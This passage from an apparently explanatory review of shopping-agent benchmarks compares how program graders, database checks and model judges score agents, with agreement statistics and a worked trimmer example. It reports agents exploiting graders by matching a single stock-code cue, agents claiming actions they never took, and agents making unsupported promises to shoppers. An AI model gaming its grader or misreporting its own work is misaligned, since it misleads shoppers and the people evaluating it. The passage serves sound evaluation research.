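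They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on each reward. Training on the strict reward gave a higher success rate in three of the four settings, by 2.1, 3.7 and 5.4 percentage points. In the fourth, which combined dialogue with customer profiles, the rates were almost identical (28.3% and 28.4%). This fits the earlier argument that agents trained with partial credit learn to settle for near misses.

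Multiplication does not address single-cue matching, since the target still scores 1, and it makes vague attributes more harmful. The shower cap with the right pattern but no "high quality" tag would drop from 0.67 to 0, even if the seller had simply left the tag out.

AgenticShop has the opposite weakness. Kim and colleagues average the checklist items, so missing the budget lowers the score no more than choosing a less favoured brand. A product that meets five of six requirements scores 0.83 even if it costs twice the customer's budget.

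DeepShop partly avoids this problem by reporting each component separately and counting a query as a success only when all of them are met. OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that browses the web and writes a report, met the product attributes in 60% of cases, the filters in 46% and the sorting preference in 59%, and met every requirement in 30%. The best web-browsing agent, Browser Use, met every requirement in 32%. On average, the web-browsing agents succeeded on 28.5% of the queries with at most one added requirement and about 10% of those with four or five. Lyu and colleagues found that agents often typed overly specific searches and didn't broaden them when nothing suitable came back, so putting every detail into a live site's search bar can make an agent less likely to succeed.

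### Matching text, checking a database or asking a model

A program that compares text gives the same answer every time, but it can be too literal. When a ShoppingBench request asked for high-waisted jeans, GPT-4.1 recommended a pair that failed because the product record said "high waist" and the target's said only "high". Wang and colleagues describe their measure as too absolute in such cases. ShopSimulator's program allows approximate matches and also looks for attributes in the title and description, much as WebShop's revised reward does. This accepts some good purchases that exact matching would reject, but it may also give credit for a phrase that means something else in the listing.

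Checking a database works well for facts such as price, stock and the contents of a cart, but it can't show whether a product is "easy to use", because no field records that. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde therefore use a program to check numbers and actions, and a language model to judge whether the catalogue supports what the agent said about a product's qualities.

A model judge handles paraphrase better than a program because it can match "simple to operate" to "easy to use", but it also introduces the risk that its judgments are wrong.

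| Benchmark | Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ShoppingBench | Program | No figure given |
| ShopSimulator | Program | No figure given |
| DeepShop | GPT-4o; people for the Deep Research systems | 86% on overall success |
| AgenticShop | GPT-5-mini | Cohen's kappa of 0.73 |
| CARTBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then a human expert | 99.69% of labels |
| ShopGym | GPT-5, with checks on page addresses | No figure given |
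| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | Program and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not measured |

These figures aren't directly comparable. If most purchases fail, a judge can agree with people most of the time by failing everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepShop's four web-browsing agents succeeded on about 16% of tasks on average. If the human graders also passed 16%, a judge that marked every purchase as a failure would agree with them 84% of the time, close to the reported 86%. Chance agreement would be about 0.73, so kappa would be (0.86 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or roughly 0.5. This is an estimate, because the human check may have had a different mix of successes and failures.

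By this measure, AgenticShop's judge looks better. Its kappa with people was 0.73, compared with 0.77 between two people judging the same items. Kim and colleagues normally give the judge information extracted from the product page. Without that information, its kappa fell to 0.44, and with only the page's address, it fell to 0.38. The test covered 50 cases.

A judge can also apply a bad checklist accurately. To test the checklists, Kim and colleagues showed a model two products that the same customer had rated, one high and one low. The model identified the higher-rated product 81% of the time with the checklist, compared with 54% when it had only the query. However, both the products and the checklist came from the customer's purchase history. If the model that wrote the checklist had seen the reviews of those products, the 81% is probably too high.

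In CARTBench, one expert reviewed 13,280 of the judge model's labels and disagreed with 41. That is 99.69% agreement, which is remarkably high for judgements about advice. If the expert could see each label before deciding, the agreement may be partly because it is easy to accept a label that looks reasonable. A stronger test would be to have a second expert label a sample without seeing the judge's labels. The judge was also one of the ten models evaluated, although the published scores use the labels that the expert confirmed.

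Agreement between two models depends on what they are judging. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde had GPT-5.4 rescore 300 conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored. The scores correlated at 0.924 for whether the agent used its tools correctly, but only 0.490 for how well it handled clarifying questions. Neither result shows that people would agree with the models.

### Grading the advice

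CARTBench treats phrases like "easy to use" most sensibly. Dai and colleagues give the agent the conversation and a fixed set of product records, about nine or ten per case on average, and grade its reply. The products are reference options rather than unique answers. Experts wrote 1,328 criteria covering required behaviour ("Core"), especially helpful advice ("Excellence"), and risks specific to the case ("Safety").

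Some criteria check whether the records support a claim about a product, and others check whether there is good reason to think the product suits this shopper. For example, a reply might accurately report that the seller calls a tin opener easy to use, then promise without support that someone with weak hands will manage it. Agents also get credit for leaving a point open when the shopper hasn't provided the answer. This goes further than the tests of asking for missing details, because an agent can earn credit by making a conditional recommendation as well as by asking a question.

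Unsupported claims about products made up 30.8% of the Core failures, and unjustified claims that a product suited the shopper made up another 22.1%. Among the ten models, GPT-6.1-Sol met 95.9% of the Core criteria but only 29.6% of the Excellence criteria, while Claude Opus 5 met 89.0% and 39.8%. No model met more than 45% of the Excellence criteria in the first full evaluation, so most of the room for improvement is in helping people decide.

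CARTBench grades advice, so it doesn't reward an agent for finding an exact target, but it also removes the need to search. The agent has only ten products to choose from and barely needs a distinctive phrase to find a suitable one. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would search a catalogue of a million products. The method also takes a lot of expert time, with nearly eight criteria for each request.

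### Grading each step

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde list ten questions about a shopping conversation and find that a grader can answer only two from the final cart: whether the agent bought exactly the right items, and whether a wrong cart has missing or extra items. The other questions include whether the agent did what it claimed and whether its searches found what the customer had asked for. To answer these, the grader needs the catalogue, a record of every action, and the schedule of the customer's requests. Without the schedule, it might penalise an agent at turn 2 for failing to find something the customer first mentioned at turn 9.

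The evaluation covered eight agents built on open-weight models, with 160 conversations each. Depending on the agent, between 30% and 57% of general shopping conversations ended with exactly the right cart. The step records showed that agents failed for quite different reasons. Qwen3.5-35B was the best at getting the items customers wanted into the cart, but it also added items they hadn't asked for. Qwen3-30B did too little, running out of turns in 63% of conversations, and was the most likely to announce an action it hadn't taken.

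These step checks mostly don't expose single-cue matching, though step checks could in principle. A search for "lemon2lop5557" counts as successful if it returns the curtain the customer wants. A stock code probably helps less here than in WebShop, because the search engine compares meanings rather than shared words. If the agent then tells the customer that the curtain is machine washable, the judge compares this with the catalogue, so a correct guess passes.

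The check on tool use is more promising. The model that plays the customer predicts which actions the agent should take next, and the agent loses marks for leaving one out. If the prediction includes opening the product's details, an agent that skips them will score lower. But the check can show only that the agent opened the page. To find out whether it used the details, researchers would still have to change the request or the shop, as in the deletion and contrast tests.

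The simulated customer can introduce a new error by adding over-specific wording mid-conversation, even if the opening request had none. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde noticed that after a failed search it sometimes gives the exact product name or another very distinctive detail, which makes the next search easy.

Checking the route can also penalise a good result, since a shopper would probably not care how the agent got there. In ShopGym's live shops, 40% of GPT-5's failures were for missing a required page address, and another 9% were for reaching the right content by the wrong route.

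### One request under three graders

A made-up request in WebShop's style is "I want an easy to use, cordless hair trimmer in k7-blue, for less than 40 dollars." The record lists two attributes, "easy use" and "cordless", and the option "k7-blue". The shopper has weak hands and needs a switch that moves easily, but would be happy with any blue. Three agents each choose a trimmer within the budget.

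- Agent A searches for "k7-blue", picks the target and reads nothing else. The target is cordless, but its reviews complain of a stiff switch. The agent promises the shopper that it will be easy to use.
- Agent B picks another cordless trimmer, with the option "blue". The listing calls it "simple to operate", and reviewers praise its light switch. The agent reports the seller's description and asks whether the shopper has trouble with any kind of switch.
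- Agent C picks a black cordless trimmer because its listing includes the words "easy to use". No review mentions the switch. The agent makes the same promise as A.

ShopSimulator's strict reward multiplies together the matches with the record. With a checklist like AgenticShop's, a model judge might check whether the trimmer is cordless, is blue, costs less than 40 dollars and has a light switch. A simplified version of CARTBench's criteria might be that the trimmer meets the definite requirements, the records support the agent's claims about the product, and the agent doesn't promise without good reason that it suits the shopper. The table also includes WebShop's original reward, assuming that the text matching accepts neither "simple to operate" for "easy use" nor "blue" for "k7-blue".

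| Agent | WebShop reward | Strict reward | Shopper's checklist | Advice criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B, another blue trimmer | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, a black trimmer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

WebShop's reward ranks the most useful trimmer last. The strict reward widens the gap between A and the other trimmers, but for the wrong reason. The checklist and the advice criteria both rank B first, because what counts as "easy to use" under them depends on the shopper.

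Even so, neither the checklist nor the advice criteria reveal that A read only the stock code. A loses a mark on the checklist because the target happens to have a stiff switch. If the target had a light switch, A would have scored 1.00 for the same actions. On the advice criteria, A could have earned full marks for the same trimmer by replacing its promise with a more cautious sentence.
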